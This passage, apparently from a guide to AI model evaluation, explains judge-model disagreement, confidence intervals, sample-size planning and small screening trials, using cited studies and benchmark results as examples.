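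A large sample can make a judge model's bias look like a finding. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, had three small models grade 29,256 answers to patients' questions about mental health, including whether each answer told the patient to seek medical care. By one judge's grades, patients who wrote without much detail got this advice more often than those who wrote with attention to detail. By another judge's grades of the same answers, they got it less often. Both differences were statistically significant. The average kappa across the comparisons was only 0.118, though stronger judge models would probably agree more often. Liu and colleagues sensibly recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree.

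Finally, the interval applies only to the model and set-up that the firm tested. A new version may do worse, as GPT-5.4 did compared with GPT-5.2 on the peer-review benchmark. The published score for a single version can also change, and readers could not predict that from a confidence interval around the first score. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% early one afternoon and 2% about two hours later. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs.

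### How many cases to use

The firm can estimate the number of cases it needs by turning the usual formula around:

number of cases = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

This is accurate enough for planning, although the firm should still use Wilson's formula for the results. For a hit rate near 80%, it gives:

| Margin of error | Faulty assessments needed | Everyday assessments needed, if 10% are faulty |
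|---|---|---|
| ±15 points | 28 | 280 |
| ±10 points | 62 | 620 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 2,460 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. To get the same precision for its hit rate on issues, the firm has to multiply the number of issues by the design effect, which raises 62 independent issues to about 88 logged ones. A firm that can't find 62 faulty assessments can still run the trial, but it should decide beforehand what it would do if the interval ran from 49% to 94%.

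A small trial is much better at rejecting a poor model than at approving a good one. Suppose the firm requires a hit rate of at least 80%. If a model catches five or fewer of ten faulty assessments, the whole interval lies below 80% and the firm can drop it. A model that really met the standard would do that badly only about 3% of the time. A model with a true hit rate of 30% would fail this screen 95% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would fail 62% of the time. The firm could therefore screen several models on ten faulty cases each and run the expensive trial only on those that pass.

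In Epoch AI's test on its own office work, even the best models produced nothing it would have accepted unrevised from an employee on any of 11 tasks. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a model with no acceptable results in 11 attempts probably has a true success rate below about 24% on tasks like these. Eleven tasks were therefore enough to show that the models could not yet do this work unaided.

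Small trials can also detect very large differences. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or the expert chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, so it could reach the same score with less than half of the computing time. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so eight tasks were only just enough to show that the model was ahead of the experts, and too few to show whether its advantage was closer to 15% or fourfold.

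Reading the output of a small trial also reveals common kinds of failure. If a model invents an inspection report in one review in ten, the firm has a 93% chance of seeing this at least once in 25 reviews. For a failure that occurs in one review in a hundred, the chance is only 22%.
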